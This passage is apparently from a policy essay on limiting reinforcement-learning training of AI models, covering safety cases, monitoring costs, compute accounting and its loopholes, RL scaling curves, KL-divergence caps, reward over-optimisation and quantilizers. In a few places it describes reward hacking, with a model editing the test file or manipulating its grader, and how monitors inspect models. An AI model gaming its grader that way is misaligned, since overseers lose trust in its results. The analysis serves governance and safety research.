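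A safety case can be much more specific. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that aims to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The AI Futures Project's example limit, about 11% a year, is roughly a million times higher and applies to a much worse disaster. Two executives whose standards differ this much could both call a run "safe enough", and the guidelines as reported wouldn't reveal the difference.

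The same sketch leaves a buffer for the gains from further training, on the order of a tenth of pretraining compute, and calls for a new safety case once the developer has used up the buffer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about a fifth of pretraining compute, so it would have needed a new case roughly halfway through. DeepSeek could then have continued as long as each new case convinced the reviewers. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, but it would be a sensible addition to OpenAI's rules, because long runs would then face more reviews than short ones.

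Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds would determine when a company has to prove that its safeguards are adequate, but a regulator would still need to know what counts as adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal also does not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored models use to produce output, though the percentage varies from job to job. According to Help Net Security, small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning.

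For a whole RL run, the increase from monitoring every attempt would be somewhat smaller, about 17% if generating attempts takes 87% of the energy, as it did for Olmo 3, and energy rises in line with compute. That is fairly small compared with the growth in compute for reasoning training when it was rising tenfold every few months, since a developer then gained another 20% in one or two weeks.

Delay is probably the greater burden. In August OpenAI reported "significant costs and delays" from its new security standards, and many jobs stayed paused while engineers moved them to safer environments. Training without live internet also requires building an offline environment for models to practise in. The November post acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases, and OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom.

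A company could reduce some of these burdens by writing weaker safety cases. A compute cap would leave less room for this. The value of OpenAI's system therefore depends heavily on how demanding its reviewers are.

### Safety engineers' criticism

AI companies borrowed the safety case from older industries, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think the companies left out much of what made it useful. The three, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, mainly object that AI safety cases usually justify a system after its developers have built it. The developer tests the finished model, fails to find a serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

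Feakins and colleagues want developers to use the safety case while decisions about design and training are still open. A company might change its post-training so that the model learns less about weapons, or its managers might ask whether a more capable design is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. The case would then record the reasons for their choice. Feakins and colleagues also want an explicit argument connecting each claim to its evidence. For example, a developer who cites a poor test score as evidence that a model can't carry out a new kind of cyberattack would also have to explain why the test would have revealed that ability.

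OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism, because they apply before and during training, and a new discovery can stop a run. But they treat RL separately from the other stages of training. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the next. For example, if a new base model can do more without writing down its reasoning, the RL team inherits a model that is harder to monitor, and the safety case for RL does not cover the pretraining decision that caused the problem.

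Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, goes further and argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead, because writing safety cases harms how people think. His concern is plausible, since a team that has to defend a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They want to fix the method and keep the tests that AI researchers have already designed.

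Buhl and colleagues, whose work is one of the targets, had already accepted some of these points. They used deployment as their main example but said that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training. They noted that some industries write one before development and keep updating it. They think setting out the argument helps a developer notice its weak points. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and they say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Requiring a safety case before continuing RL can't supply that knowledge, but it could still do a great deal of good if a team without a convincing argument had to stop.

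A count of the runs that reviewers had refused or changed would be good evidence that OpenAI's safety cases affect its training. Outside review is another check, and the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the work of one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, the claim that training gave models no incentive to work against their developers, and a safety case for an RL run depends on much the same claim.

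Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding. OpenAI can't demand a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

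## Whether compute measures the amount of reinforcement learning

Compute is the most usable measure of RL. A company roughly plans it before a run, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies. Epoch AI accepts this but has three objections to policies based on compute. First, a FLOP used for RL can add much more ability than a FLOP used for pretraining. Second, much of the compute that shapes a model falls outside the usual count. Third, a model's abilities also depend on the tools and thinking time it gets after training. But a ceiling on RL first needs an agreed way to count compute.

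### What goes into the count

By the usual estimate, generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters, so an attempt takes 8N per token, excluding scoring. If the developer penalises drift from the starting model, a copy of that model also has to process the attempt, which adds 2N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes that copy and gives a total of 10N per token.

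Other researchers count the same work differently. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also includes the copy but gives 8N for GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, because it counts only one pass by the trained model over the text before the update. It gives 14N for PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the scores. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out the copy and also gets 8N, or 6N if another model wrote the attempts.

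The table applies these conventions to a model with 32 billion parameters and attempts of 10,000 tokens, under the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed for post-training.

| Convention | FLOP per token | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 10N | 31 million |
| *Neural Thickets*, GRPO | 8N | 39 million |
| *Neural Thickets*, PPO | 14N | 22 million |
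| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, the model's own attempts | 8N | 39 million |
| The same paper, another model's attempts | 6N | 52 million |

A regulator could remove most of these differences by choosing one convention. It would also have to specify which parameters N counts. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so a count based on the full trillion would be about thirty times too high. These are ordinary accounting problems that could be solved quickly.

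It is harder to tell which computing counts as RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that splits the chips into two groups. Generator chips produce attempts, using software optimised for running finished models. Trainer chips update the model's parameters and send them to the generators.

The chips that generate attempts in RL do the same kind of computation when they serve customers. An attempt becomes part of RL only when the developer scores it and passes it to the chips that train the model, so an inspector who watched only the generating chips couldn't tell how much RL was happening. Watching only the training chips would let the inspector count updates, but would miss the grading and the discarded attempts. If a company trains on work its model did for paying customers, the tokens generated for those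 customers are also training data.

### Where the count becomes arbitrary

The compute needed for scoring varies widely. An ordinary processor can run the shop's tests in a few seconds, which adds almost nothing to the count. Suppose the developer instead uses a grader model of the same size, which reads the 10,000-token attempt and writes 2,000 tokens of assessment. That adds 24,000N FLOP to the original 80,000N, an increase of 30%. A grader ten times as large would add 240,000N and quadruple the total. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute used to evaluate rewards when it compares ways to allocate a roughly fixed RL budget. That seems right, since a company can use its compute to run a better grader.

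Training the grader also takes compute. Epoch AI points out that regulators' counts leave this out, although OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a company trains one grader and uses it in ten RL runs, a regulator could defensibly count all of the grader's training compute toward each run, a tenth of it, or none.

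Discarded attempts matter even more. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generated tokens separately from training tokens. On a hard problem, a model might need 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens before one succeeds. Generating all 50 takes 1,000,000N FLOP, while training on the one success takes 60,000N. Counting only the attempts used in the update would miss about 94% of the compute.

A second company could then train its own model on the successful attempt and report 60,000N, having done none of the searching. Epoch AI describes a similar gap in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Most rules would count only the compute used to train the small model. Synthetic data has the same problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about a quarter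 as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch calls that an extreme case.

Merging runs creates another loophole. A company under the 10²³ ceiling could give five copies of a model 9 × 10²² FLOP of RL each, with each copy trained in a different subject such as programming or mathematics, and then combine their parameters or train a single model to imitate all five. Every run would be legal, but the finished model would have benefited from 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP of RL. The regulator could add up every run that contributed to a model. But developers use old models to write data for new ones, so the total would grow with each generation even if nobody did more RL. The rule would need a cut-off date before which runs don't count, and any date would be somewhat arbitrary.

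Even the update may not look like RL. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) splits it into two steps. The software first uses the scores to set a target probability for each attempt relative to the others, then trains the model towards those targets with cross-entropy, the error measure that developers also use in pretraining. If the eight attempts in the checkout example were equally probable at first, the two successes would get targets of 38.5% each and the six failures 3.8% each. A company could fairly describe the second step as supervised training on weighted examples, so a rule that defined RL by its update formula would be easy to avoid.

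*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* mixes pretraining-style text into the RL stage, so two runs with the same number of RL updates can use different amounts of compute. To compare runs, the paper subtracts the compute used for the pretraining they all share and reports the rest as one figure. A regulator could similarly limit all compute after some fixed point in pretraining. That would avoid arguments about which updates are RL, but it would also restrict a lot of ordinary training.

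### Two figures for the same run

Two estimates of the compute used for RL in DeepSeek's R1-Zero differ by a factor of about five. Epoch AI put it at a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's own paper, put it at 3.75%, or 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

The second figure appears to compare chip-hours, which don't give the same shares as FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in RL, because generating text uses them less efficiently. If a company split its chip-hours equally between the two and got 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 12.5% in RL, RL would account for half the hours but a third of the FLOP.

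That difference can't justify the one-fifth estimate, because it works in the wrong direction. An H800 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that Epoch assumes. In 100,000 hours at full speed, it would do 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 12% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for the base model. At 5% to 20% of full speed, the run would have used between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1% to 2% of pretraining. On these assumptions, the one-fifth figure was at least eight times too high.

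The difference between the two estimates could decide whether the run was legal. R1-Zero used about six times the compute allowed by the proposed post-training ceiling if the one-fifth figure is right, but would have been well under the ceiling if the lower figure is. A rule meant to stop training like R1-Zero would therefore need a ceiling lower than 10²³. A single disclosed number, the chip-hours, was enough to reveal such a large error, which is encouraging for supporters of limits.

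### How much ability the compute buys

Legislators chose compute thresholds when they could roughly predict a model's ability from the compute used to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that reasoning models undermine this assumption. In an example from Epoch AI, o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions and 95% on difficult mathematics, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch believes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training used less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Spending that compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

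RL may still be predictable in its own way. Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of this, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For most of it they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model tried each of these 16 times. The average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

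R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the success rate before RL. A is the plateau the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens out.

In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave plateaus within about 0.02 of one another. An official who saw a run's early results could therefore have a fair idea of what stopping it at a given point would prevent, at least on problems like those in training. However, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, nobody can reliably identify the plateau unless some runs go on long enough to approach it. A strict ceiling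 would prevent those runs.

The prediction holds only for a given model and training recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and the plateau rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This change would hardly affect a regulator's FLOP count. The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had improved the rest of the recipe, so researchers can't add up the gains from separate improvements. Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens, and larger batches of problems each slowed the model's early progress but raised the plateau.

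Some improvements affected only the speed of training. In one, the generators kept working while the trainers updated the model, which reduced idle time and brought the model to roughly the same plateau sooner. The study measured compute in GPU-hours, so this counts as greater efficiency. It would help a company under a limit on GPU-hours much more than one under a limit on FLOP.

The effect of RL compute also depends on the starting model. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found the same dependence in chess, using models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters that were pretrained on human games and then given RL on puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster.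 A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A fixed limit on RL compute therefore allows more capable models whenever pretraining improves.

On a toy task, Kaddour found that two update methods got very different results from the same number of attempts. The task was to reverse a string of ten symbols, with a reward only if the whole string was right. GRPO left errors in 50.4% of the strings and his method in 7.4%. Experiments on large models have not shown a gap this large.

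### A ceiling loses its effect as recipes improve

Under a fixed compute ceiling, a model's final performance still depends on the recipe, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks before RL, so R₀ is 0.2, that B and C_mid are both 1, and that a law caps RL at four units of compute. At the cap, the model has made four-fifths of its possible gain, since 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. It reaches 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.52, with a recipe whose plateau is 0.6, and 0.68 with a better recipe whose plateau is 0.8.

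| Ceiling on compute | Score with the old recipe (A = 0.6) | Score with the new recipe (A = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The new recipe needs about 1.14 units of compute to match what the old recipe did with four. The old recipe could not have reached 0.68 even with unlimited compute, so someone who set the ceiling by studying the old recipe would have thought that score impossible.

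Real curves may not fit the equation this neatly. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the equation to interpret results, not as a universal law. A higher benchmark score might come from a higher plateau, a faster approach to the same plateau, or a change in how the score was measured. Only the first would let a company under the ceiling reach scores that no amount of compute could reach before.

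A ceiling on individual runs also leaves companies free to look for better recipes. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took less than a quarter of their total GPU-hours, and most of the rest went to testing and comparing methods. Epoch AI finds that companies, too, spend most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. Counting only the final run, Epoch AI says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it thinks GPT-5 probably used more when experiments are included. A company that had to stop its main run early could use the spare chips for hundreds of small runs, which is how researchers find a recipe with a higher plateau. The AI Futures Project's caps on a company's total compute for improving capabilities would cover those experiments.

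### Ord's estimate of RL's returns

Ord bases his estimate of RL's poor returns on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times more compute for thinking raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL needs 10,000 times more compute to produce the same rise as 100 times more thinking. A later graph, covering o1 and o3, shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold.

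By the same reasoning, he estimates that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL. This is partly because RL provides so little information per hour of training, according to an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

How much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to a company's total training compute depends on how much RL it already does relative to pretraining. If it raises RL from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute, the total grows by only about 9%. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

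Ord's figures also suggest an easy way to compensate for a ceiling. If ten times more RL is worth about the same as three times more thinking, a company that had to cut its RL by a factor of ten could let the model think three times as long. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes most of the recent improvement to this extra thinking, which a limit on training compute would not restrict. The company would pay for it every time someone used the model. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a threefold increase in cost would be offset within about eight months.

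Extra thinking helps only with tasks the model can do at all, so it wouldn't replace RL entirely. Tools can provide some of the capability that extra thinking can't. Epoch's third objection to compute rules is that software such as Claude Code, which gives a model access to files and other programs, makes the model far more capable without further training.

Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original graphs, and each graph has only a few points. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply with compute as standard GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL efficiently when RL was such a small part of the budget.

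A fixed ceiling is a weak rule whether Ord or Epoch is right. If Ord is right, cost will soon limit RL anyway, so a ceiling a little above today's level would change almost nothing. If Epoch is right, much of the progress will come from better recipes and practice tasks, which a ceiling doesn't restrict.

### How much of training is now RL

xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably not far off.

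The clearest claims for 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled RL 20-fold on an unchanged base model and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor says that additional training and RL made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released two versions later. If the other 15% is Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Composer 2.5 was built, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot.

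Neither claim comes with a FLOP count, and the 85% includes further training that isn't RL. Cursor's shares may also be unusually high because it builds single-purpose models on top of other developers' models. But R1-Zero's RL probably used only a few per cent as much compute as its pretraining, so RL's share has almost certainly risen.

Experiments give some reason to expect RL to take a large share of training compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share for RL in a small chess model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Cursor's share could fall again, since it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Outsiders can do little more than guess the share for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a legislator who wanted to limit RL to, say, half of a company's present level would not know what number to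 set.

### Lowering the ceiling over time

Supporters of a ceiling can answer many of these objections by proposing to lower it regularly. In the invented example, reducing the limit from 4 units to 1.14 would keep the score at 0.52 despite the better recipe. Reducing it only to 2 would still hold the score to 0.60 instead of 0.68. A regulator who misjudges the improvement still slows progress, which may be enough for someone whose main aim is to gain time. Epoch AI also thinks compute can help regulators decide which models deserve scrutiny, even if it can't be used to predict their capabilities precisely.

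The ceiling could also depend on the base model. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A rule could use both measures and allow less RL for a base model with lower loss, since the chess experiments suggest that such a model gains more from each unit of RL. Companies would then have some reason to make their loss look worse than it is, as Kaplan warned, but the RL count would limit what they gained by doing so.

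The ceiling gets harder to lower the further it falls. If it fell from 10²³ FLOP by a factor of 3.5, as in the example, sixteen H100s at full speed could reach it in less than three weeks instead of ten. Many more groups could then break the rule, and with equipment that is easier to hide. A lower ceiling would also restrict more harmless training, and it wouldn't make models that companies had already trained under a higher ceiling any less capable.

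### What would settle the question

Companies could settle part of this by publishing, for each run, the tokens generated, the tokens trained on, the size of the model, the compute used by graders, the chip-hours, and how much of the training data came from other models. Outsiders could then apply any counting convention and see whether it changed which runs crossed the line. If several reasonable conventions ranked the runs in nearly the same order, the arguments about graders and discarded attempts would matter much less than they seem to now. Publishing the figures would reveal something about the companies' methods, so companies might prefer to show them to an auditor first.

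The more important question is how quickly recipes improve. Every six months, an independent laboratory could apply the best available RL recipes to the same base model and measure how much compute each needed to reach a given score, counting all compute the same way each time. The tasks should include long hacking exercises as well as mathematics. The laboratory should repeat the test on a stronger base model, because the rate of improvement may depend on the starting point. If the compute needed fell by about a factor of three every year on most kinds of task, officials could write a schedule for lowering the limit into the law. If it sometimes fell tenfold in a month, officials would always lower the limit too late.

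## Whether optimisation pressure can be measured directly

A compute limit restricts how much compute a developer can use for training. People who worry about reward hacking care more about optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushed the model towards whatever scores well. Two runs with the same compute can differ greatly in optimisation pressure, since tasks that the model always passes or always fails use compute without changing the model. Researchers usually measure the pressure by how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started.

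### KL divergence

The standard measure of that movement is KL divergence. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces output y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the model that entered RL, then

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

To calculate the divergence, one divides each output's probability after training by its probability before training, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the outputs that the trained model produces. The divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits, and is zero when the two models are identical.

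In the checkout example, the starting model fixed the discount bug in a quarter of its attempts. If RL raises this to 90% without changing the mix of attempts within the successes or within the failures, each kind of success becomes 3.6 times as likely and each kind of failure 0.13 times as likely. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 3.6 + 0.1 × ln 0.13, or about 0.95 nats. If RL instead taught the model to rely entirely on a trick that it used to try once in a million attempts, the divergence would be at least 13.8 nats. The larger divergence deserves attention because people testing the starting model would probably not have seen that trick.

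An auditor with access to both models could estimate the divergence by having the trained model generate some attempts, computing the probability each model gives to every token, and averaging the difference between the logarithms. Running the starting model over an attempt takes about a quarter as much compute as generating the attempt and training on it, so checking one attempt in a hundred would add about 0.25% to the compute of the run.

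A rule limiting drift would need to specify whether to measure it per token or per attempt, which prompts to use, and which model to compare against. A drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 10,000-token attempt. If a model behaves as before on 999 prompts out of 1,000 but has moved by 10 nats on the last one, its average divergence is only 0.01 nats. A company could also split a long run into five parts and measure each from the end of the previous one, so that it reported five small drifts instead of one large one. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the reference model, but then harmless fine-tuning would also use up part of the allowance.

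### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can apply optimisation pressure without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The usual formula for the resulting divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.2 nats for 64 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Doubling the number of answers adds less than 0.7 nats.

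*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The formula's value keeps rising with the number of samples, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because further samples change nothing once a good output has turned up.

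The same is true of any pass-or-fail grader. If a quarter of attempts pass, and the grader chooses at random among those that do, the divergence can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. For 64 attempts, the formula gives more than twice that. The formula is accurate when every output is rare and the grader gives each one a different score, as it might with essays. A regulator who applied it to programming tasks would greatly overestimate the divergence.

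Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers outscores a single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 98.5% for 64 answers and 99.9% for 1,000. Going from 64 to 1,000 answers therefore raises the limit by only 1.4 percentage points but adds 2.7 nats of divergence, so a large divergence can go with a small practical change.

### True reward rises and then falls

KL divergence became a popular measure partly because of an OpenAI experiment that linked it to over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while the quality that people want gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward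 models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these smaller reward models, using either RL or best-of-n, and measured how the gold reward changed.

It rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

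- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the small reward model's mistakes outweigh them. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the team chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. β fell steadily as the reward model got larger, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation pressure.

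A table shows what these curves would mean for a rule, using invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.2 and β = 0.05 for RL.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 400 | out of reach | 1.00 |

A cap of 4 nats would stop best-of-n exactly at its peak but stop RL after a third of its possible gain. A cap of 16 nats would let best-of-n lose everything it had gained while RL was still improving. (Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁷⁴ answers to reach 400 nats.)

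The real experiments showed the same kind of mismatch. RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each RL update builds on the previous one, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Changes unrelated to the reward can also increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. This is a problem for a regulator, because companies use different methods and change them often.

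Divergence worked much better as a measure within a single method. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

The safe amount of drift also depends on how a company maintains its grader. Gao and colleagues estimate that if a developer divides a run into k stages and trains a fresh reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k. With the invented RL coefficients, four stages would raise the gold reward at 400 nats from 1.00 to about 2.4. This assumes the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, which nobody had checked. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a cap based on old practice would stop careful developers much too early.

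### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's RL curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe amount of drift depends on the reward model's training data. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. The result resembles picking the best item from a pile. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n items is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so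 they can't identify anything much better than the best of 2M. Training the model beyond that point just exploits the reward model's mistakes.

The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. The starting allowance depends on how well comparisons made for one prompt generalise to others, which is hard to know. The formula is therefore more useful for adjusting an allowance than for setting one.

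To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 70 billion parameters to judge answers, then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For the smallest model, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't really separate the two, but it rules out growth in direct proportion to the data, which explained only 57%. The results were similar when about a third of the judgements disagreed with the gold model's true preference.

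Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a calculation that approximates the ideal result of RL with a drift penalty. They left training a language model with RL for later work.

Smooth curves may also not appear in RL on programming tasks, where the grader is often a program and its errors are particular bugs. A model may complete thousands of episodes before it first edits the test file, then switch to that strategy within a short stretch of training. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might fail once models could manipulate the grader deliberately, and the models that regulators worry about in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3.

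### How much a score can teach

Another approach is to count the information that the grader supplies. If a model passes a fraction p of its attempts, a pass-or-fail score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a 50% pass rate this is 1 bit. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always a failure that everyone expected. A rare success is very informative when it happens, at 6.6 bits, but the model has to produce about a hundred attempts to get one. A million episodes at a 50% pass rate could therefore supply twelve times as much information as a million at 1%.

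Under the GRPO algorithm, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. With eight attempts per task and a 1% pass rate, all eight fail 92% of the time, so only about 8% of groups produce an update, compared with about 99% at a 50% pass rate. A cap on episodes would therefore mainly penalise companies that gave their models hard tasks, even though those models learned nothing from much of the computing.

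A regulator could correct for this by adding up H(p) over the run instead of counting episodes. Developers already record pass rates, so the calculation would be easy. For a task that starts at a 1% pass rate and ends at 99%, the information per episode would rise to 1 bit when the pass rate reached 50%, then fall.

The total is only an upper limit on what the model learned. Some of the information repeats what the model learned from earlier episodes, and the update may fail to use the rest. The limit also rises with more detailed grading. A score from one to ten can carry up to 3.3 bits, so if a grader scores each of 20 steps this way, one episode can supply up to 66 bits. A company under a cap on episodes would have a strong incentive to grade in more detail, and a cap on bits would at least remove that incentive.

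However, the number of bits doesn't depend on whether the model learns something good or bad. In the checkout example, an edited test supplies as many bits as a real fix. Counting bits can make two companies' episode totals comparable, but it can't show which company trained the safer model.

### Limiting how much likelier an action can become

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one of the simplest rules that come with a mathematical guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem she wanted to solve by describing a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. If the system always picks the most profitable strategy, it might well pick one that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted source of strategies, such as those that human traders use, ranks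 them by expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

The quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. Suppose the traders' strategies cause a crash one time in a million and q is 1/64. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked strategies and makes each of the others 64 times as likely. Even if every strategy that causes a crash is in the top group, the chance of a crash rises only to 64 in a million. This limit holds even if nobody knows beforehand which strategies cause crashes.

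A KL limit is far weaker than a separate limit on each action. The quantilizer's divergence from the traders is ln 64, or 4.2 nats, but another system with the same divergence could cause a crash about 35% of the time. KL divergence averages the changes over everything the system does, so a huge increase in the probability of one action can fit within the average. The quantilizer limits the increase for every action separately. So does best-of-n, since an answer can't become more than n times as likely if it has to turn up among n samples. This is an advantage of best-of-n over RL, even when the two have the same divergence.

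The guarantee depends on some demanding assumptions. The trusted source has to be safe enough already. If human traders caused a crash 1% of the time, the limit for q = 1/64 would be 64%, which is nearly useless. A benefit in one case must not offset harm in another. The system also has to rank whole plans rather than each decision separately. If it makes ten decisions in a row and picks each from the top tenth, some sequences can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted source.

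RL on long tasks exceeds the limit almost immediately. If training makes each token of a 10,000-token attempt 1% more likely, the whole attempt becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely, though the change may be harmless. A quantilizer also can't find strategies that the trusted source would practically never try, and developers use RL partly to find such strategies. The rule would suit a company picking good plans from a model it already trusts, but it would do little to regulate the training of a new one.

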